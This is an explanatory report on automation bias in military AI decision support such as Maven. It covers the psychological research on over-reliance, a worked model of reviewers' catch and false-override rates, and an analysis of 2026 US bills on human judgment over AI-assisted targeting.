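# Measures against automation bias in military decision support: laws, training, interface design and written justification

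## What automation bias is and what a remedy can change

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence. Psychologists began to measure it in aircraft cockpits in the early 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced an engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters of the pilots followed the advice, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, one quarter made the same mistake.

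Armed forces now face a version of this problem when they choose what to attack. Many use decision support systems, which are software that sorts information or recommends a course of action while a person still formally makes the decision. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, ten times what was possible before. At that pace, a habit of approving recommendations without checking them could do great harm. The strike on the Iranian town of Minab is one reason the subject matters outside military staff colleges.

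Measures against automation bias are legislative, organisational or technical. Legislative measures impose a duty through a statute, a directive or an international text, such as the United States' requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (the human judgment standard). Organisational measures change who reviews a recommendation, how reviewers are trained, how long the review lasts and what reviewers must write down. Technical measures change what the software shows, in what order, and what the user must do before an approval goes through. A statute cannot by itself make a tired analyst check a recommendation again, so legislative measures have to work through training, staffing or software, for example by obliging a ministry to run a course or buy a better interface.

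### The errors and their neighbours

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. The usual military example is the US Army's Patriot air defence missile system, which mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operators had already noticed errors in some of their displays.

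An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Real military cases are harder to find, probably because the error leaves no alert, approval or log entry. Maven's computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each potential target in a live drone or satellite feed. In a hypothetical case, an analyst who has learned to look only inside the boxes may miss a missile launcher under netting, or a group of civilians at the edge of the frame, that anyone watching the whole picture would have seen.

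Complacency is the reduced monitoring that comes before either error. Researchers usually define it as detecting fewer system malfunctions when automation runs a task than when a person does it by hand. The Patriot crews are again an example. The system had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, and critics later faulted the training for drilling routines at the expense of judgment. Crews came to trust the system "without question", a phrase Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote from an earlier study. This habitual complacency led to commission errors on particular days.

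People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. It often sets in after someone has seen the machine make a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. In the 2024 account by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the crew instead "did not seem to recognize the information" and reported a descending military aircraft. The remedy would be a reason to trust the system if the crew distrusted it, or a clearer display if they misread it.

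Under the definition, a wrong approval counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. For Jovchevski and colleagues, this means the operator could have recognised the evidence as contradictory with good effort and the expertise the role calls for. That excludes a file on another network that takes an hour to open, or a check for which the workload leaves no time. If a commander sets a quota that allows a few seconds for each target, they would attribute the fault to how the commander uses the system, not to the operator's mind. This is a philosophers' definition, and some writers apply the term more loosely, but the distinction matters in practice because training operators to be more sceptical does nothing if they have no means of acting on their scepticism.

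The aim of a remedy is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants, rather than trusting it more or less in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference, and a person can fail at either.

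Measuring automation bias takes more than counting approvals. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI that errs unevenly, has each person decide alone before seeing the AI's advice. A person over-relies by switching from a correct decision to wrong advice, and under-relies by keeping a wrong decision despite correct advice. If the first decision already agrees with the advice, there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI. An officer who approves 98 of 100 nominations may therefore be approving them without scrutiny, or may be carefully checking the output of a very good system.

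### From detection to approval

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, which Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense from several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the mission phase, where a false identification can lead directly to an attack. Decision support systems are used in several phases and do harm only if a person acts on a false output, which is why automation bias matters for them.

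The table follows one target through the cycle. It combines CSIS's description of Maven with the planning stages that *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lays out for American air operations.

| Step | What the software does | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels an object in drone or satellite imagery | An analyst opens the image and confirms or rejects the label |
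| Development and nomination | Gathers other reports on the same place and helps to rank the target against others | Analysts ask whether the reports are independent, how old they are and what else stands nearby |
| Legal and command review | Presents the assembled file | Legal advisers and senior officers ask whether the target is lawful and what harm to civilians to expect |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel | Planners compare the proposed weapon with the effect they want |
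| Approval | Shows the target and the chosen option on one screen | The commander approves, refuses or sends the file back |
| Execution and assessment | Sends the order to the firing unit after approval, then shows imagery of the result | A crew that can see the target may call off the attack; analysts compare the result with the plan |

Software makes a recommendation at three of these steps: labeling the object, ranking the target and proposing the weapon. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), an article that argues for judging each kind of military system separately, distinguishes support for processing intelligence from support for nominating targets and finds distinct difficulties in each. A wrong label is a factual mistake that a second look at the image may expose. A wrong ranking is harder to see because the reviewer would have to know which targets the software placed lower and why.

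The person who signs the approval is also far removed from the raw material, because by then a label has become a nomination and then a file. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy analysis of military AI risk, warns that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it" and produce recommendations that are hard to verify independently under time pressure. The commander can reject what is on the screen but has no obvious way to ask for what was left out.

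Later checks can make up for this if they draw on other evidence. According to an article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, Israel's stated procedure uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of work on a target. Under that procedure, later stages add corroboration and a review by legal advisers, who verify the facts as well as the law. This is a strong safeguard on paper, but its strength in practice depends on whether the adviser sees the underlying intelligence or a summary that repeats the software's label.

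Faster targeting has left less time for these checks, though slowness was never a safeguard in itself. The American joint air tasking cycle takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, including about 24 for target development and nomination. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to shorten it, and they rightly criticise the old method, in which staffs kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides that stopped matching one another. Such version errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. By contrast, *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account of a US Army corps using detection software with Maven, reports that the corps showed in a January 2023 exercise that it could complete its approval and review process for sensitive targets within two hours. That may be ample time for one target but too little for a hundred on the same afternoon.

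### Why people follow the machine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the two main explanations researchers offer for automation bias: users overlook signs of an error, or they consider the system's judgment better than their own. The better remedy depends on which explanation applies.

On the attention account, people follow the machine because checking takes effort and they have little to spare. Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues described the machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of this research tied both complacency and automation bias to how people divide attention between tasks. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise that review, the bias grows when software recommends a specific action instead of supporting analysis, and when users are not shown the system's confidence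 in each case. Workload, time limits and how a team divides accountability also affect it.

In a 2017 experiment by David Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system, sometimes with correct software advice, sometimes with incorrect advice and sometimes with none. In simple cases, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The researchers attributed this partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias, in which a person follows the cue without consulting the evidence against it.

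If automation bias is a problem of attention, the remedy is to make checking easier or unavoidable. A commander can cap the number of targets per reviewer or relieve the reviewer of a second task. A designer can display contradicting reports beside the recommendation, or add a hard stop, an alert that blocks the action until the user meets a set condition, such as opening the latest image. However, Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 review of the field found automation bias even in people who had only one task, such as reading heart traces, so a lighter workload may help less than the attention account suggests.

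The deference account starts from misplaced trust, where the person may look at the contrary evidence, understand it, and still go with the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. Their main example is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts abandoned their own assessment to follow contradictory AI advice. This improved the result 29 times and spoiled a correct evaluation 38 times (about 7% of all estimates). Time pressure did not make the experts defer more often, but it made the damage larger when they did.

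A good objection to reading those 38 cases as bias is that an expert who is unsure, and whose software has usually been right, may be behaving sensibly by deferring. The experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that calibration depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. This is fair when the user knows the system is weak on the case in hand, as in their example of a loan officer who knows that the training data underrepresent gig workers. It is less convincing when the user has no such knowledge, and 38 losses against 29 gains is not a large imbalance.

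A 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues gives firmer support to the deference account. Players judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then received advice and decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to defect, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Many players therefore acted against their own judgment of the evidence when the advice had an AI label, though the stakes were those of a laboratory game.

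If the problem is deference, the reviewer has already seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, so showing it is not enough. The remedy has to change how much weight the reviewer gives the machine. Training can include the system's real failures and the conditions that produce them. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "epistemic friction" in the form of reflection machines, which prompt users to examine their reasons, and defeaters, which present considerations against the recommendation. Cognitive forcing, a related step, makes users think before they accept advice, for instance by recording their own judgment first. A justification rule requires a person to record reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. If only an alert override (a decision to proceed against a warning or recommendation from the system) requires a written reason, agreement becomes the easy option.

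Information about errors can also backfire. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, and then explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid. Participants seem to have found it reassuring to know why the aid might fail. A training course that teaches a system's limitations could have the same effect.

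The two accounts sometimes overlap. In the standard review of the attention account, Parasuraman and Manzey described complacency and automation bias as responses induced by overtrust. Skitka and colleagues found that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when all the relevant data were easy to reach, while vigilance and effort mattered much more when the data took work to find. Maven makes data easier to reach by replacing what a Pentagon official counted as eight or nine separate systems with one. If Skitka's pattern carries over to targeting staffs, which nobody has shown, putting everything on one screen would ease the attention problem and leave deference as the larger part of what remains.

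Some people defer to a system to protect themselves, a motive that neither account covers. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the reliability of risk-assessment software but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions. An officer who expects blame for overruling a system, but none for following it, has the same incentive. Changing who answers for a wrongful strike might alter that incentive, but improving the display or teaching officers about cognitive bias does not.

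### The arithmetic of a remedy

Every remedy that makes reviewers reject more bad advice risks making them reject more good advice as well. Four numbers keep track of this. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation, which happens in *p*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens in (1 − *p*)*c*. The fourth number is the sum:

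share of right decisions = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

A hypothetical system makes 1,000 recommendations with *p* = 0.9, so 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A remedy raises the catch rate from 0.3 to 0.6 and the false override rate from 0.02 to 0.06.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the reviewer accepts | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong, and the reviewer rejects | 30 | 60 |
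| Right, and the reviewer accepts | 882 | 846 |
| Right, and the reviewer rejects | 18 | 54 |
| Right decisions in total | 912 | 906 |

The remedy prevents 30 wrong acceptances but causes 36 wrong rejections, so it lowers accuracy by six right decisions. It may still be worth using, because the two mistakes are not equally harmful. If each wrong acceptance leads to a wrongful strike and each wrong rejection to a missed target, the remedy does more good than harm when one wrongful strike counts for more than 36/30, or 1.2, missed targets. Most people would put the figure far higher for a planned attack on a building, where staff can usually look again the next day. The choice is less obvious for an air defence crew, because a target they miss can sink their ship. A year before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark.

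The threshold depends heavily on how accurate the system is. The remedy is worthwhile when a wrongful strike counts for more than (*p* × the rise in *f*) / ((1 − *p*) × the rise in *c*). If the same remedy is applied to a system that is right 99 times in 100, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 13.2, because there are far more good recommendations to spoil and far fewer bad ones to catch. A remedy that suits a mediocre target detector can therefore do more harm than good on an excellent one.

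Better accuracy does not remove the need for a remedy, though. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. In the formula, *c* tends to fall as *p* rises. Suppose an upgrade halves the invented system's errors, from 100 to 50 per thousand, but reviewers relax and the catch rate drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The number of wrong recommendations that get through stays at 40 per thousand.

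*Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine decisions, has a more detailed formula that breaks *c* and *f* into their components, starting with how often the person would be right alone. Suppose an unaided reviewer is right 60% of the time, abandons a correct judgment for wrong advice half the time, and, when mistaken, takes correct advice 95% of the time. If human and machine errors are independent, the catch rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the false override rate is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, the figures in the "before" column. To reach a catch rate of 0.6, this reviewer would have to stop giving in to wrong advice entirely. In this model, more friction or scepticism could not raise the rate further, because the reviewer cannot catch errors that they would have made too. Only better evidence or more skill could. If a decoy fools both the camera software and the analyst,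 the real ceiling is below 0.6.

The same study uses signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Making reviewers more suspicious of all advice raises both *c* and *f*. Helping them tell good advice from bad can raise *c* while *f* stays the same or falls. If an experiment reports only how many wrong recommendations participants caught, readers cannot tell which of these effects occurred, and a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

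Adding reviewers also changes both rates. If three reviewers each have the original rates, judge independently and can each block a strike, together they would catch about 66% of the wrong recommendations and reject about 6% of the right ones. If all three read the same summary and miss the same errors, the catch rate stays near 30% and the extra reviews only take more time.

The formula leaves out omission errors because it counts only recommendations. A reviewer could reach a catch rate of 1 and still miss every launcher and every civilian that the software didn't flag. Counting those misses takes a separate test in which the examiners know everything in the picture. Measuring *c* and *f* requires knowing only which recommendations were right, but in war the staff often learn this late or never. Most usable figures therefore come from experiments and exercises in which someone planted the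 errors beforehand.

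## United States law and proposed bills

The main American rule on human control of weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In 2026 several members of Congress proposed putting this human judgment standard into statute, and some wanted to extend it to the software that finds and ranks targets.

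### What the directive covers

The directive applies to weapons and defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may help to find, track and prioritise them. Both kinds need an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development begins, and again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are some supervised defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

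The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that picks its own targets after launch can comply if the commander exercised enough judgment over where, when and against what to use it. The directive leaves the department to decide how much judgment is enough.

Planning software mostly falls outside these rules. Suppose Maven mislabels a truck in drone footage as a missile launcher, ranks it near the top of a target list and proposes a howitzer battery to strike it, and a colonel approves. Neither Maven nor the howitzer is an autonomous weapon under the definition, because Maven does much of the target selection but does not fire, and the howitzer fires an ordinary shell that cannot select a target. The directive's strictest rules therefore do not apply to the labeling step, where the mistake happened.

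A lawyer could argue that Maven is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive lists cueing and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions and Maven passes orders to the firing unit. The directive's interface rules would then apply to Maven, but its senior review requirement still would not. The House Armed Services Committee does not seem to have relied on this argument, because its version of the annual defense bill would direct the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports this provision and quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling it a "big change".

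Wider coverage alone would do little about over-trust. A colonel who approves every target nomination in four seconds has full authority over the use of force and may sincerely believe that four seconds allows an appropriate level of judgment. The standard does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do catch.

### The proposals and their reach

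Senators introduced the bills in June 2026, in a year when American forces had used AI heavily in the war with Iran. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. Two days later, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. All of these sponsors are Democrats.

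The proposal with the best prospects was the Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The Arms Control Association traces most of the text's language on autonomy to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial portions to the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the base text. But the text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reports that the Senate committee advanced its bill 18 to 9 and the House committee advanced its own 44 to 12.

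The proposals differ most in what they cover.

| Proposal | What it covers | Does it reach target-list software? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Autonomous weapons and military AI | In part: several of its design duties make sense only for a weapon |
| House committee bill | Mission planning and target selection, through a revised directive | Yes |
| Kelly | "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" | Yes for the general duties, no for certification before fielding |
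| Schiff (HALO Act) | Weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon system |
| Gillibrand | AI that supports lethal targeting, including "intelligence fusion or target recommendation" | Yes |

The verbs in Schiff's HALO Act describe Maven almost exactly, but the bill applies them to an "autonomous weapon system or semi-autonomous weapon system". A Pentagon lawyer who regards Maven as a planning tool could conclude that the bill does not cover it. Gillibrand's wording leaves less room for that argument because it regulates a use of AI, regardless of the system the AI is part of. The House committee's wording has a similar effect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the new guidelines would cover AI-enabled systems "intended to support" or to make recommendations.

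Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed a separate bill. The Arms Control Association groups it with the other Democratic senators' proposals, which would limit domestic surveillance more specifically than the committee text does. Domestic surveillance is a different issue from whether an analyst checks a target.

### Human judgment and responsibility

The Senate committee would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The first phrase comes from the directive, which does not define it. The second comes from Kelly's bill, which defines it as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". Under that definition, a person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, intervene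 in or stop the use of force, and ensure that the law is followed.

The word "informed" helps, since an officer who knows nothing about the target can hardly exercise informed agency. But the definition requires an ability, and people with automation bias often fail to use an ability they have. The pilots in Mosier's simulator, for instance, could have checked their engine instruments. Kelly's human judgment clause, like the committee's, mainly ensures that a capable person is present.

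Schiff's HALO Act goes further by requiring action. A designated commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" and is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed". A clumsily drafted clause also says that interfaces, doctrine and training must require commanders and operators "to analyze the output". This addresses over-trust, because approving an output without analysis would break the rule, but compliance would be hard to verify. Rereading the software's summary might pass as analysis, although it adds no evidence.

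The accountability clause could weaken officers' incentive to follow software to protect themselves from blame, because the commander would answer for a strike whatever the software recommended. However, the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the system, who may never see the image. The captain or civilian analyst who decides whether to open it would still have that incentive, unless the commander puts similar pressure on them.

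Section 231 of the House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was an even plainer example of a rule about human presence. It provided for a pilot program on technology to prove that a human authorized a consequential action, and which human it was. Reliable proof that a particular major approved a strike would help an investigator and prevent anyone from forging the approval, but it would not show whether the major had looked at the evidence.

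### Interfaces and training

The committee text, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would require systems to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe for manual control, and give controllers adequate monitoring data. These features make sense for a drone that is already searching for a target, but they add little to a target list, because the commander can already reject targets and rarely does.

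Kelly's bill imposes similar duties, but its qualifications could make them ineffective. All of its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control also apply only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer who builds a weapon with no means of interruption could cite the design as the reason. The duty to give operators enough information about "decision logic" to understand and oversee the system is more relevant to planning software, and it lacks the second qualification.

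Schiff's interface clause would do more to help the person judging a recommendation, because it would require systems to provide feedback, in real time or close to it, on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". If a file identified a building as a barracks, and the screen showed that the newest image was six years old and that all three supporting reports came from one informant, the reviewer would have a reason to doubt that particular target. Such a warning would do more to help reviewers judge how far to rely on the system than a general instruction to be careful. It would help mostly if automation bias comes from inattention. A reviewer who believes that the software has already allowed for the image's age may read the warning and approve the target anyway.

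The Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also listed a section 1650 on "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". Knowing where an output came from would serve the same purpose if the reviewer saw that information when making the decision, and not only in an archive.

Kelly's bill is the most specific on training. It would require "regular proficiency assessments in manual target identification, threat assessment, and engagement procedures". The stated purpose is to keep operators effective when autonomous systems fail, but the same skill also lets a reviewer catch bad recommendations. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was right 60% of the time when working alone caught 30% of the machine's errors. Suppose practice raises the unaided score to 80%, and the reviewer still abandons a correct judgment for the machine's wrong one half the time. The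 catch rate rises to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The false override rate falls from 0.02 to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, because the reviewer makes fewer mistakes that could lead to rejecting good advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations, right decisions rise from 912 to 931. Few remedies improve both rates at once. The figures are invented and assume that the human and the machine make independent errors, but the example suggests that Kelly's clause may be more useful than its wording implies.

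The bill would also create certification "in human-machine teaming, not just system operation" and retraining after software updates. Retraining matters because an update can change which errors a system makes, and operators trained on the old version may watch for the wrong ones. Schiff would require quarterly review of the training and doctrine that teach commanders and operators a system's limitations. Section 1649 of the Senate committee bill was more tentative. It provided for an assessment of how AI affects "warfighter skill retention", which could show that analysts are losing the ability to read imagery but would not give them practice at it.

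None of these texts specifies what a trainee should be able to do when a recommendation is wrong. A course could cover the causes of automation bias and certify its trainees without improving how often they catch wrong recommendations. The training experiments discussed later show that this risk is real.

### Records, testing and incident reports

The proposals agree most on record-keeping. The Senate committee would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. Kelly and Schiff would both add "human operator actions", and Schiff would also record the accountable commander's actions. An investigator could use such a log to establish, for example, that an officer approved a file after six seconds without opening the satellite image. Officers may also check more carefully if a supervisor reads the logs and they know it.

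Both bills tie the records to "post-engagement review". A rejected recommendation produces no engagement, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects valid targets could go unnoticed. A list of operator actions contains clicks and times but not reasons. A justification rule would require an officer to write down why a recommendation deserved approval, but Kelly's bill does not. The later discussion of hospital alerts covers the evidence on such rules.

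Under the committee text, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions, would have to confirm that systems function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Schiff uses nearly the same sentence but adds "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". This addition matters because a detector that separates tanks from trees may still confuse a family's pickup with a militia's. Both versions, however, test only the machine. A finding that it is right 95 times in 100 would not show what the human reviewer does in the other five cases.

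One sentence in the HALO Act concerns the reviewer, and it is the closest these bills come to a direct measure against automation bias. Under it, testing "may include testing on how human operators respond", to ensure that they have "enough time to exercise judgment and can reject or challenge suggestions or recommendations". This testing is optional, and operators' responses are not on the next subsection's list of what testing "shall include".

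Replacing "may" with "shall" would be a small amendment with a large effect, particularly if it also specified a test method. In an exercise, examiners could plant 20 wrong nominations among 200, have an ordinary targeting staff work through them at wartime speed, and report how many wrong and how many right nominations the staff rejected. A program office would then have a catch rate and a false override rate to report alongside its software's accuracy. Such a test could fit under the benchmarks for "human-machine team performance" that Kelly and Schiff both mention, although Kelly's apply only to AI components in autonomous weapons.

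The director's office may have too few testers to take on this work. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office by two thirds in the same year that the Senate committee proposed to give it new duties. With few testers, the required tests would be delayed or shallow.

The incident repository in the committee text would collect system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Kelly's version, which the Pentagon would model on aviation safety reporting, is more specific. It includes "human-machine interaction failures" and cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The last phrase usefully covers wrong recommendations that an alert analyst stopped, which would otherwise go unrecorded. Operators could also report doubts about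 reliability or the interface "without fear of reprisal".

Such a repository would still overstate how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose analysts receive 100 wrong recommendations, reject and report 30, and approve the other 70. If investigators later discover 20 of the mistaken approvals, the repository holds 50 cases and shows a catch rate of 60%. The true rate is 30%, because another 50 errors remain undiscovered. The repository would also rarely include right recommendations that reviewers wrongly rejected, so staff who used it to design remedies would see the benefits of suspicion more clearly than its harms.

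Omission errors also fit the categories poorly. If the software never flags a launcher and the analyst never looks for it, nobody has selected a target wrongly and no control has failed. Kelly's catch-all category for other safety-related events could cover such a case, but only if someone notices the omission.

The House committee's bill devoted section 1502 to an "AI incident and vulnerability reporting program", and Schiff's proposal would place a repository with the testing director. Both could supply examples of real failures that might help trainers and designers reduce over-trust, but neither directly reduces it while a reviewer is looking at the screen.

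### Senior approval

The main control in Gillibrand's bill is written approval before deployment. AI for target recommendation would count as a "high-consequence" application, and the Pentagon could not approve it for operations until a senior official "determines in writing" that it met requirements covering realistic testing, legal review, logging, fallback procedures, training and monitoring after deployment. That official could not rank below an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon would notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of a category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

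Two items on the bill's list could help a reviewer. The Pentagon would have to document "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions", and set out how operators override a system and "the circumstances requiring such actions". For instance, a rule might require an analyst to reject any match based on a single image more than a month old. Such a rule gives the analyst clearer guidance than a general permission to be sceptical, and a subordinate who is nervous about overruling the system could cite it as justification. The bill does not require the official to check that people follow such rules, and the list applies only "as appropriate to the application".

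The written determination in Gillibrand's bill covers the software, not individual targets. Even after an under secretary signs a thorough determination, a staff could approve 300 target nominations without scrutiny and not breach it. The notice to Congress covers a category, so replacing the detection model within an approved category would not require a new notice. On this reading, the bill controls which tools reach the reviewer and what documentation comes with them, so it affects over-trust indirectly.

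The competing proposals would not require senior approval for target-list software. The committee text would codify the directive's existing review of autonomous weapons. Kelly would require certification only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. Schiff would require review of every system the HALO Act covers, except semi-autonomous weapons that cannot function autonomously. That exception excludes the systems in which a person approves a machine's recommendation, presumably because the drafters treated the person as the safeguard, as the directive does.

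### The case for a statute and the objections

The best argument for legislation is that a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote. Schiff's HALO Act ties the Pentagon to its AI ethics principles and its responsible-AI plan "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so a later secretary could not meet the statute by weakening those documents. A statute can also create duties toward Congress that an internal policy is unlikely to contain. Kelly's bill, for example, would require regular reports to the defense committees and a classified briefing on incidents at least twice a year.

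Outside groups have made the case more broadly. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for the authorization act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Giovanni Rocco welcomes the draft's review of AI models and its incident repository.

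Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), thinks Congress is responding to a fear of legal and ethical exposure if autonomous systems kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". This is a fair reason to legislate, but a statute could fully address it by requiring an identifiable decision-maker, even if that person approved everything on the screen.

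One objection to the bills is that they repeat existing policy, and the human judgment clauses largely do. Small Wars Journal describes Kelly's provision as codifying the 2023 policy, and the committee would codify the directive's review process. Putting the policy into law has some value if one official could otherwise withdraw it. But supporters tend to overlook the risk that, if Congress enacts the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, the law will be as vague as the policy and may share its focus on weapons that fire by themselves. The Pentagon could then answer questions about target lists by pointing out that Congress had considered the matter and legislated for something else. The House committee's plan to extend the directive avoids this problem, although its effect on over-trust would depend on guidelines that the Pentagon itself would write.

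The duties that go beyond existing policy, such as the repository and the notice to Congress, are harder to dismiss as duplication, but they are also the most open to the complaint that rules slow the force. How much a duty would slow it depends on when the duty applies. Software can write a log while the staff works, which adds almost no time per target. Training takes people away from their desks for days, usually before a campaign. Senior approval delays a new tool, perhaps by months, but does not affect the pace of strikes once the tool is in service.

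Repeated approval is the larger burden. The HALO Act would require a new review when a system's algorithms, mission or expected targets change materially from the approved version, and Kelly's certification calls for retesting after "any significant software update". If a developer improves a model every fortnight and a review takes two months, troops will spend much of their time using a version that the developer knows to be worse, which could lead to civilian deaths as well as missed targets. Because of the exemptions for senior approval and certification, this burden would fall mainly on autonomous weapons and much less on the planning tools where automation bias is the main concern.

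Only a few duties would slow individual decisions. Schiff's bill, for example, would require analysis of the output, and "independent review and analysis" by the designated commander before an attack on previously unauthorized targets. If analysis means opening the image and reading the underlying report, it might take several minutes, and a staff handling 1,000 target nominations a day would need more people or fewer targets. The objection is correct to that extent, although a check that took no time would probably be ineffective.

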